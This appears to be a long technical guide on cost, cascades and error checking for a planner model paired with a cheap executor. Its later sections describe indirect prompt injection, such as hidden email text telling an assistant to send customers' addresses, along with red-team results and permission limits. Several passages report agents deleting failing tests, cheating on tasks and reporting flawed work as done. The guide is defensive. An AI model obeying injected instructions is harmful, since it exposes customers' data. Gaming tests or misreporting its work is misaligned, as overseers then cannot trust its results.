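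The subagents' reports should be short because Wonder reads them at $0.004 per 1,000 tokens. Four reports of 150 words come to about 800 tokens and cost a third of a cent. Four full transcripts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $0.32, nearly 20 times as much as all of Ember's work on the job.

Ordinary software can combine the changes and run the shop's tests. Wonder then reads the reports, the combined changes and the test results, and either finishes the job or sends a subtask back with a corrected brief. It needs the changes as well as the reports because agents often report success when they have failed.

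### What the mixed job costs

The 40-call job costs $1.09 if Wonder does all of it. In the mixed version, Wonder makes one call to plan and one to merge, and Ember makes the original 40 calls. Wonder's two calls each use 20,000 tokens of new input and 2,000 of output. The table assumes that every executor needs the same number of tokens.

| Arrangement | Planner | Executor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
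| Wonder alone | | | $1.092 |
| Wonder with Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.240 | $0.039 | $0.279 |
| Wonder with Ember 1.0 | $0.240 | $0.025 | $0.265 |
| Wonder with Ember 1.1 | $0.240 | $0.016 | $0.256 |
| Wonder with a free executor | $0.240 | $0.000 | $0.240 |
| Ember 1.1 alone | | | $0.016 |

The mixed version with Ember 1.1 costs less than a quarter as much as Wonder alone. Wonder makes two of the 42 calls but accounts for 94% of its cost.

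Further cuts in the executor's price therefore make little difference. Version 1.1 does this job for 36% less than version 1.0, but the mixed job became only 3% cheaper. A free executor would save another 6%. A developer who prefers Haiku because its code is more likely to satisfy a maintainer can use it instead for about two cents more per job.

Larger savings have to come from the planner. If the merging call starts with the same 15,000 tokens as the planning call, and they are still in the cache, the bill falls from $0.256 to $0.199. Ember could also read the files first and send Wonder a summary. If this halved the input of both Wonder calls, it would save $0.08 before caching, but the plan would be worse if the summary left out something important.

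Extra rounds quickly use up these savings. If Ember gets stuck and Wonder has to make another call of the same size, that call costs $0.12, over seven times as much as Ember's work on the whole job. With nine Wonder calls, the mixed version costs more than Wonder alone. Higher reasoning effort has a similar effect. If Wonder used 10,000 output tokens per call instead of 2,000, its two calls would cost another $0.32.

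Artificial Analysis measured a larger cost gap on longer tasks at max effort. Wonder cost $6.95 per task in the Intelligence Index, about 90 times as much as Ember 1.1, compared with 67 times for the 40-call job. At Wonder's prices, Ember's tokens would have cost between $4.40 and $6.30, depending on how much of the input came from the cache. Wonder therefore probably used more tokens too, so a developer should measure Wonder's token use before relying on an estimate based on Ember's.

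### Routers and cascades

A router can be a simple rule, such as sending all customer email to Ember and all changes to the payment code to Wonder. It can also be a model, such as Ember itself, which could route a request the length of one of the shop's emails for about $0.00014.

The router must estimate how hard a job is before any model has tried it. "Fix the spelling of the tax label" and "fix the rounding of the tax total" look similar, but changing the rounding may also affect invoices and refunds. In a cascade, Ember tries the job first, and the difficulty is judged from its attempt.

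Suppose Ember can do 80% of the shop's coding jobs, and that both the router and the cascade's check identify those jobs correctly. For 1,000 jobs of 40 calls each, the models would cost:

| Arrangement | Cost of 1,000 jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Wonder alone | $1,092 |
| Wonder plans, Ember 1.1 executes | $256 |
| Cascade, 80% of Ember's results accepted | $235 |
| Router, 80% of jobs sent to Ember | $232 |
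| Ember 1.1 alone | $16 |

These figures exclude the cost of the cascade's checks and of undetected failures. The router saves only $3 over the cascade because Ember's 200 failed attempts are cheap. With a good automatic check, the cascade is usually the better choice because it tests Ember's actual result instead of predicting it.

In the cascade, a job that Ember fails takes longer, because Wonder starts only after Ember has finished and the check has run. Ember may also have made changes that need to be undone. The harness can restore the original code files before Wonder starts, but it can't take back an email to a customer. A router or a planner is safer for work that can't be undone, unless Ember only prepares the action and the harness carries it out after the check.

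Routers and cascades suit many separate jobs of varying difficulty, while the planner arrangement suits a single large job in which a few steps are much harder than the rest. Developers can also combine these approaches. For example, Wonder might do the hardest subtask itself and have Ember try the others, with a separate check for each.

### When a cascade saves money

Let c be the cost of the cheap model's attempt, k the cost of the check, S the cost of the strong model and a the share of attempts that pass the check. Every job needs an attempt and a check, and the rejected share also needs the strong model:

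```
cost of the cascade per job = c + k + (1 - a) × S
```

The alternative is to use the strong model for everything, at a cost of S per job. The cascade is cheaper when

```
a > (c + k) / S
```

Without the check, c / S is 1.5% for the 40-call job ($0.016 / $1.09) and 1.1% for the tasks in the Intelligence Index ($0.077 / $6.95). Ember 1.1 would pay for all its attempts if only one or two jobs in a hundred were accepted.

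Checking the work by running the shop's tests costs almost nothing. If Wonder reads the changes instead, using 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, each check costs $0.10 and the required share rises to 11%.

At $30 an hour, a five-minute check by a person costs $2.50, more than twice as much as having Wonder do the job, so a cascade with this check always costs more than unchecked work from Wonder. If the shop would have a person review Wonder's work too, the cascade saves money when a exceeds (c + k) / (S + k), which is 70% here.

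The formula so far treats every accepted result as correct. Let e be the share of all jobs in which the check accepts an error that Wonder would not have made, and let L be the average cost of such an error. The cost becomes

```
cost of the cascade per job = c + k + (1 - a) × S + e × L
```

and the cascade saves money when

```
a > (c + k + e × L) / S
```

Suppose the tests accept 80% of Ember's results, but 5% of all jobs contain an extra error that the tests miss. A programmer takes an hour to find and fix each one, at a cost of $50. For 1,000 jobs, this comes to:

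| | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 attempts by Ember 1.1 | $16 |
| 200 jobs redone by Wonder | $218 |
| 50 extra errors at $50 each | $2,500 |
| Cascade in total | $2,735 |
| Wonder alone | $1,092 |

The errors account for 91% of the cascade's cost and make it two and a half times as expensive as Wonder alone. The cascade saves $858 on models, enough to pay for at most 17 errors. Reducing the error rate by one percentage point would save $500 per 1,000 jobs, while the price cut from version 1.0 to 1.1 saves $9. Developers should therefore improve the check before they look for a cheaper model.

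Small jobs follow the same pattern. Sorting 10,000 of the shop's emails costs about $80 on Wonder and $1.40 on Ember 1.1, assuming equal token use. If each misrouted email wastes $0.50 of someone's time, extra mistakes on only 1.6% of the emails (158) cancel the saving.

### What experiments with cascades found

Researchers have tested cascades mainly on single judgments, such as whether a document meets a condition or a piece of writing meets a standard. These judgments are closer to sorting email than to a 40-call job. Most of the experiments also predate Ember.

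A test suite can't check a judgment, so many of these cascades use the cheap model's confidence instead. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a weak model judges first, and a stronger one takes over only if the weak one isn't confident enough. The confidence threshold comes with a statistical guarantee of how often accepted judgments will agree with people's. This is possible because even a weak judge can often predict when people will agree with it.

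*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the idea to factual errors. The judge labels a summary as hallucinated or not, and the cascade accepts the label only if the judge is confident. Under the judge's instructions, omissions don't count as hallucinations. A contract summary that omits the termination clause could therefore pass with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help, because "not hallucinated" would be the correct label under those instructions.

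A developer could estimate Ember's confidence by asking it the same question several times. For example, the harness could have Ember sort each email three times, at a total cost of about $0.0004 per email, and send the email to Wonder if the answers differ. Ember might give the same wrong answer three times, so this method also needs a trial on emails whose correct queue is known.

The choice of threshold strongly affects the saving. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) compares several cascade methods on seven collections of documents, with 100 runs for most of them. The table shows how many documents two of the methods, LOTUS and BARGAIN, handled without the strong model, and how many of their runs met the accuracy target.

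| Collection | LOTUS, handled cheaply | LOTUS, runs on target | BARGAIN, handled cheaply | BARGAIN, runs on target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovReport | 94% | 100 | 80% | 98 |
| PubMed | 91% | 100 | 36% | 97 |
| Enron | 77% | 100 | 28% | 98 |
| Legal | 82% | 87 | 11% | 100 |

Both methods had an average accuracy of 97% to 99% on all seven collections, but BARGAIN used the strong model far more often. This extra use was justified on the legal documents, where LOTUS missed its target in 13 of 100 runs. On the other six collections, LOTUS met its target in every run, so BARGAIN's extra use of the strong model mostly added cost. Developers can't know in advance which kind of collection they have, so they need a sample of documents with known answers to find out.

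The choice of cheap model also affects how often the strong model is needed. When the researchers replaced the cheap model with the one from ScaleDoc, another system, both methods needed the strong model more often on every collection. The share of court documents that LOTUS handled with the cheap model fell from 93% to 46%. BARGAIN handled only 0.02% of the legal documents with ScaleDoc's model.

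The cascade rule gives the savings from these shares. For long documents with short answers, most of the cost is new input, and Ember 1.1's price for that is 1.75% of Wonder's. If Ember did as well as the cheap models in the study, even the 11% share on legal documents would cut Wonder's bill by about 9%. With a share of 0.02%, the cascade would cost more than using Wonder for everything.

Cascades seem better at reducing costs than at improving accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) put small decision models, which choose among fixed answers, in front of language models that grade work against a rubric. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and measured the results on the other half, across 50 different splits. On most sets of graded work, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much. When the judges worked with the whole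 rubric, a matching cascade was that much cheaper on only four of nine sets.

More expensive fallback models never raised a cascade's accuracy more than 1.7 points above the best single judge. The paper's subtitle helps explain this by describing the decision models as "wrong in the same places" as the language models. Passing difficult cases to a stronger model doesn't correct mistakes if it makes the same ones. Ember and Wonder may also share mistakes, given how Meta trained Ember.

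On two of the sets, ELLIPSE and HelpSteer2, one cheap decision model was more accurate than all three language models. Cascades that started with it beat their fallback models by 17.4 and 8.9 points. A developer should measure both models on the task before assuming that the expensive one will correct the cheap one's errors.

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) tested a cascade in which a keyword matcher scored texts from 0 to 1 and passed only those scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 to a language model. On one set of British financial rules, the cascade was right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the language model alone. On the harder Consumer Duty rule, the cascade was right 67% of the time, compared with 74% for the language model alone.

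The gap on the Consumer Duty could be chance, since the study had only 80 test scenarios and the uncertainty ranges overlap. But this design would be expected to score lower. If a text contains all the right keywords but still breaks the rule, the matcher gives it a high score and doesn't pass it to the language model. Cascades with Ember have the same weakness whenever Ember gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

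### Evidence for small models in agents

Most of the evidence on agents consists of arguments and customers' statements. NVIDIA's position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues against the usual practice of sending all of an agent's requests to one large model, because many of them are simple compared with what such a model can do. The paper also outlines a procedure for moving an existing agent to smaller models.

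*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for complex reasoning over several steps, safety-critical judgments and combining information from long texts. Its reasoning is that coordination and data exchange often limit agents more than the model's general knowledge does. If so, a faster model alone won't speed up an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a database.

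Both papers support the general idea of an executor like Ember, but they can't show how often Ember completes a subtask correctly, and neither pairs it with a planner.

Meta published endorsements from early users including Box, Cline, Oracle, Cloudflare and You.com. Yashodha Bhavnani, Box's vice president of AI products, reports that Ember can reach the right overall risk rating when it reviews contracts. She says it can also screen candidates against a detailed brief and flag borderline ones who qualify as alternates. Bhavnani calls its accuracy on Box's own test "impressive" but gives no score.

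Saoud Rizwan of Cline writes that Ember excels at subagent work such as coding and document analysis. Neither Rizwan nor Bhavnani names the planner, says what share of subtasks had to be redone, or compares the cost with that of using a single model. Their statements give developers a reason to try Ember for this kind of work, but not enough information to estimate a or e in the cascade rule.

### The case against a planner

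Ember may not need a planner for coding. In Muse Code, Ember 1.1 scores two points higher than Wonder on the Coding Agent Index, and Artificial Analysis puts the cost per task at $0.08 for Ember and $7.59 for Wonder. If Ember does whole coding jobs at least as well as Wonder, the shop might spend $0.24 on a plan and get no better result.

Two points is a small lead, however, and the index tests each model alone. Wonder could still be better at planning, and it leads Ember by three points on the Intelligence Index, which covers more kinds of work. Neither Meta nor Artificial Analysis reports results for the two models working together, so there is no published measure of how much a plan from Wonder improves Ember's work.

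A developer can measure this by running the same jobs with and without the planner. The planner adds $0.24 per job. If a failed job costs $5 to fix, the planner pays for itself by preventing about one failure in 20 jobs. If a failure costs $50, preventing one in 200 is enough. A trial of 50 jobs could detect a large improvement, but not a reduction of one failure in 200 jobs.

The same $0.24 would also pay for 14 more attempts by Ember. When automatic tests can check whether a result is good, the harness can run Ember several times and keep the first result that passes. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 88% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because Ember is more likely to fail at a job it has already failed once, and each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong result to pass the tests.

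Ember could also write its own plan. Planning and merging calls of the same size cost less than half a cent at Ember 1.1's prices, which brings the 40-call job to about $0.02. This setup keeps the benefits of subtasks and parallel work, so it is a useful comparison for judging whether Wonder is worth paying for.

Dividing a job can also lose information. The subagent writing the confirmation email might find that the shop's email software can't send attachments. If its 150-word report omits this, Wonder may plan to send a return label as an attachment. A single agent would still have that fact in its history. The 40-call job reaches 78,500 tokens, less than a tenth of Ember's context window, so it doesn't need subagents to save space.

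Muse Code reduces this loss by keeping background agents active for the whole session, so they don't have to start each subtask from nothing. But Agentpedia, a site with guides to coding agents, warns that such agents "can also preserve a bad assumption for longer". For example, an agent that wrongly concludes early on that all prices include tax may apply that assumption to every later subtask.

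Coordination takes developers' time too. When the finished form doesn't work, someone has to find out whether the fault is in the plan, a brief, a subagent's code or the merge. A new model version can also change how well the existing briefs work, and Meta replaced Ember 1.0 after four weeks. At $50 an hour, one day of this work costs $400. The mixed arrangement saves about $0.84 per job compared with Wonder alone, so it takes nearly 480 jobs to recover that $400.

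Planning at the start also works poorly when the difficult decision comes later. In the double-charged tax example from the first section, nobody could write a good plan until an agent had read the code and found the functions involved. Ember could start alone and call Wonder once, when it has to decide which function it can change without breaking refunds. With 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, that call costs $0.12, half as much as having Wonder plan and merge the whole job.

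## Catching errors and resisting hostile instructions

In the cascade from the previous section, undetected errors cost far more than running both models, and they become more likely as a job gets longer. If Ember gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a 40-step job without an error about 67% of the time (0.99^40).

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
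| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% |

Real jobs differ from this model in two ways. First, agents correct many of their own errors. For example, an agent that requests a missing file gets an error message and tries another name. Second, errors lead to more errors. If Ember misreads a price at the third step, every later step that uses the price is wrong too.

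If the harness's checks catch and fix 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 40-step job succeeds 92% of the time.

Checking each subtask is better than checking only the finished job. With a perfect check at the end and a complete restart after every failure, a correct result takes about 60 steps on average. If the job has four subtasks of ten steps, and the harness checks each one and repeats only those that fail, the average falls to about 44. The extra steps cost less than a cent on Ember, but checking early also keeps other agents from building on a wrong result.

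### Common failures and their checks

These are typical failures in the online shop's work:

| Failure | Example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong format | "Refund request" instead of the queue name "refunds" | Schema validation |
| Misread value | $1,680 instead of $1,860 from a scanned invoice | Compare the total with the sum of the lines |
| Wrong tool argument | An invoice number in the order_number field | Look up the order and its owner |
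| Unfinished work reported as done | 180 of 200 prices updated | Count the changed records |
| Weakened tests | A failing test deleted | Run tests that Ember can't edit |

Schema validation takes almost no compute, so the harness can run it on every reply. But $1,680 and $1,860 both fit the schema even when only one is correct, so the harness also needs rules about the content. For a contract, the renewal date has to come after the start date, and the notice period can't be longer than the contract.

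For extraction, the developer can also ask Ember to return the exact sentence that contains the answer. A program then searches the document for that sentence and rejects the answer if it isn't there. This catches invented facts, but it doesn't catch answers taken from the wrong sentence, such as one that gives the renewal date of an older contract mentioned in an appendix.

Tests are the best check for code, as long as Ember can't change them. The brief for save_return in the previous section lets Ember edit test_returns.py and asks it to continue until all the tests in that file pass, so Ember could finish by deleting a failing test. The harness should keep a second set of tests outside the folder Ember can edit.

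Some models cheat like this far more than others. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety results from the AI testing company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Since two Gemini 4 models differ this much, a result for Muse Wonder wouldn't be a reliable guide to Ember.

Checks can also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the evaluator had rejected a valid result. In the previous section's cascade, the tests rejected 200 of Ember's 1,000 results. If 15% of those rejections were mistaken, Wonder would redo 30 jobs unnecessarily, for about $33. That is less than the $50 cost of one missed error, so strict tests are usually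 worth it.

Spot checks are useful for work that no program can judge. A person compares a random sample of Ember's answers with the originals to estimate the error rate, but this doesn't catch errors outside the sample. Small samples can also mislead. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 50 contains no errors 36% of the time.

A model may complete a job once by luck, so a trial should repeat each job. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis, Artificial Analysis runs each task five times and counts it as solved only if all five answers are correct. A model with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass a task only 59% of the time.

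A second model can check the more important facts. For example, the shop could have both Ember and GPT-6 Luna extract the renewal date from its 120,000-token contract and send the contract to a person if the dates differ. The input would cost about two cents in total. Luna should not see Ember's answer, since it might just agree with it. A model from another company is a better choice than Wonder, because Ember may have learned some of Wonder's mistakes. The check could still miss an error if both models misread the same smudged digit.

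Human approval makes sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as large refunds or an email to every customer. Someone who has to approve 300 small actions a day will probably stop reading them. The harness should show the approver the original email, the order and the exact amount, because Ember's summary may repeat the error the approver is supposed to catch.

### Errors in office work

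Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) shows that agents' reports reveal little about such errors. In this test, which produced Haiku's good browser result, a program checked each item in the saved files, and three models scored 98%.

The firm examined the errors of seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. The models were instructed to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of a limitation, so a harness that relied on the reports would have accepted those flawed files.

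Repeating a task often doesn't help. For four of the models, including Haiku and Luna, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. So having Ember sort each email three times, as in the previous section, would probably miss many errors.

Avoiding screenshots is more effective. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher when they could run code on the files instead of using the browser. The cost per attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 for GPT-6.1 Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Claude Opus 5.5. Code reads the exact value of a cell, so the model doesn't have to read small print on a screen. If the shop's sales figures are in a spreadsheet file, Ember should get the file and a tool for reading it.

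The study's main results are for other models, and Ember may fail in other ways. Ember 1.1 leaves 61% of OSWorld's long desktop tasks unfinished, and misreading alone is unlikely to explain this. In Qian's audit, poor planning and failure to check results caused more of the genuine failures than errors in carrying out actions. The two studies are compatible because the best models could already plan and carry out nearly all of Artificial Analysis's tasks, so most of their remaining failures came from misreading.

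### Errors that no agent takes responsibility for

A job can also fail even when every subagent has done its own part correctly. In the shop's returns form, the database function might refuse a late return while the page shows the customer a confirmation that it was accepted. Each part passes its own tests, and the fault appears only when someone uses the whole form.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by giving the same tasks to single agents and teams. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

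The agents couldn't achieve both goals, so they had to choose between saving money and catching more cases. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to catch 95%. Even with no unnecessary treatments, this would cost $1,445 per patient.

In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts, and eight coders wrote one part each. This is similar to Wonder dividing the returns form among Ember subagents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, and the researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times.

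| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap.

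Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. It worked better to make one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could edit any file. Teams with a safety lead caught 26 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams did. A written safety specification from the manager added 15 points alone, and the two measures together added 32.

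The combination was also the most reliable remedy in a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. But diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in this task. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task and the smallest in this one, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily make a safer team.

For the returns form, Wonder could list faults that must never occur, such as a page confirming a return that the database has refused. The subagent that tests the whole form could then be responsible for fixing any such fault, with permission to edit all of the form's files. The subagent's ten calls cost about half a cent at Ember 1.1's prices.

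This precaution is easy to take, though the study is only indirect evidence for it. The researchers tested only Claude models, never paired a strong planner with weaker executors, and chose tasks with conflicting goals. The shop's agents would rarely face such a conflict, but they could just as easily fail to test the finished form.

### Prompt injection

Some errors result from attacks. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) gives documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as examples. An email to the shop might ask a normal question about a lamp, then, in white text on a white background, ask the assistant to send the last ten customers' addresses to the sender. A person sees only the question, but a program that extracts the text passes both parts to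 Ember.

The attack can work because the developer's instructions and the email reach the model as tokens in the same input. The model learns during training to treat them differently, but it can fail to do so. The developer can mark where the email begins and ends and tell Ember not to follow instructions inside it. This may help, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

In a competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in this way. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

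Those models are older than Ember, and the participants were competing for prizes, so the rates don't predict how often a shop's email would hijack Ember. But a low success rate per attack isn't enough protection on its own. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who sends 200 different attacks has a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

Ember's role makes it especially exposed to hostile instructions. When a planner delegates reading to Ember to save money, Ember processes customer emails, supplier PDFs and web pages, all of which strangers can write. Hostile text also stays in the job's history. If Ember opens a bad page on the fifth of 40 calls, the page is part of the input for the other 35 unless the harness removes it.

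The planner, Wonder, never opens the page, but Ember's report might repeat the hidden instruction, and Wonder might then follow it using its more powerful tools. Reports with fixed fields, such as an order number and one of three return reasons, leave less room for this than free text.

### Limiting what Ember can do

No instruction reliably prevents these attacks, so the harness should limit the damage a successful one can do. The same limits help when Ember makes a mistake.

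| Job | What Ember is allowed to do | What an attacker could achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting email | Choose one of four queues | Send an email to the wrong queue |
| Answering order questions | Look up this customer's orders and draft a reply | Put false or unwanted text in the draft |
| Fixing code | Edit a separate copy and run tests offline | Add harmful code that a reviewer then has to catch |

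The most dangerous agents can read untrusted text, access private data and send messages to outsiders. An attacker who controls such an agent can make it send out the private data. Removing any one of these abilities blocks this kind of theft. The email sorter has no access to the customer database, so even a successful attack can't reveal a customer's address.

For order questions, the harness can restrict get_order to the logged-in customer's orders. It adds the customer's identity from the login to every database request, so Ember has no field for entering someone else's. This also prevents a mistaken order number from revealing another customer's order.

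Coding agents need particular care because a terminal gives them broad access. For example, commands that Ember runs may be able to read the environment variable that holds the API key. The harness should therefore run those commands in a separate environment without the key or any customer data, and block internet access except to sites the job needs.

When a job needs both untrusted text and powerful tools, the developer can split it between two agents. For example, an agent with no tools reads a customer's email and returns only an order number and a reason. A second agent, which never sees the email, uses those fields to prepare a refund. An attacker could still make the first agent return a wrong order number or reason, but the harness can check the number against the customer's account, and a person can approve the refund.

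These limits can also block useful work. A safety lead needs to edit every part of the program, and an agent that can't go online can't look up an unfamiliar error message. The developer can give the safety lead access to all the files in the separate copy and have a person handle publication on the shop's website.

### What Meta and others have tested

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers capabilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes" in three areas: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The questions include whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack computer systems. A reassuring answer matters to the public, but the shop can't tell from it whether Ember will copy an invoice correctly.

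Meta published the updated framework in April along with a safety report for Muse Spark, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The later report on Spark 1.1 is more relevant to agents. It gives results for all three areas and for attacks by red teams, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Those attacks included prompt injection against agents.

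For Ember, the results tables in Meta's two launch announcements cover only ability, with no figures for prompt injection or the framework's three areas. Meta's announcement of version 1.1 has a safety section and links to an evaluation report. Developers can check there for how often hidden instructions succeeded and how often Ember asked for human input before a high-impact action. A success rate is useful only with the number of attempts and a description of the attackers, since a fixed list of old attacks is much easier to resist than people who adapt their attacks.

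The security company Irregular tested Spark's hacking ability. Its paper, *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, reports that Spark solved four of six hard or expert-level single challenges at least once but couldn't complete a full attack. These results can't be used to judge Ember 1.1, which is a different model with a higher Intelligence Index score than Spark 1.3 and might do better or worse.

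Meta's article *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) covers the safety of Muse, the company's own agent. Developers who call Ember through the API from their own harness may not get the same protections, because some of an agent's protections are usually in the software around the model.

Outside tests of Ember, including those by Artificial Analysis, have mostly measured ability. Two independent sources now publish safety results for models. Gray Swan's tracker, which had 78 model reports in early December, includes a test of indirect prompt injection. A new index from Artificial Analysis measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists malicious tool calls for a later version of the index, so a good score on the current one wouldn't show that Ember can safely read a stranger's email while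 it has access to a refund tool.

The shop can run its own test by adding a harmless hidden instruction, such as "choose the repairs queue", to 300 old emails that belong in other queues. If Ember never follows it, the true success rate for that kind of attack is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce at least one success in 300 independent attempts 95% of the time. Other wordings might still work, so the shop should vary them. At Ember 1.1's prices, 300 emails cost about four cents, so the shop can afford to repeat the test whenever Meta releases a new version or the developer changes the instructions.
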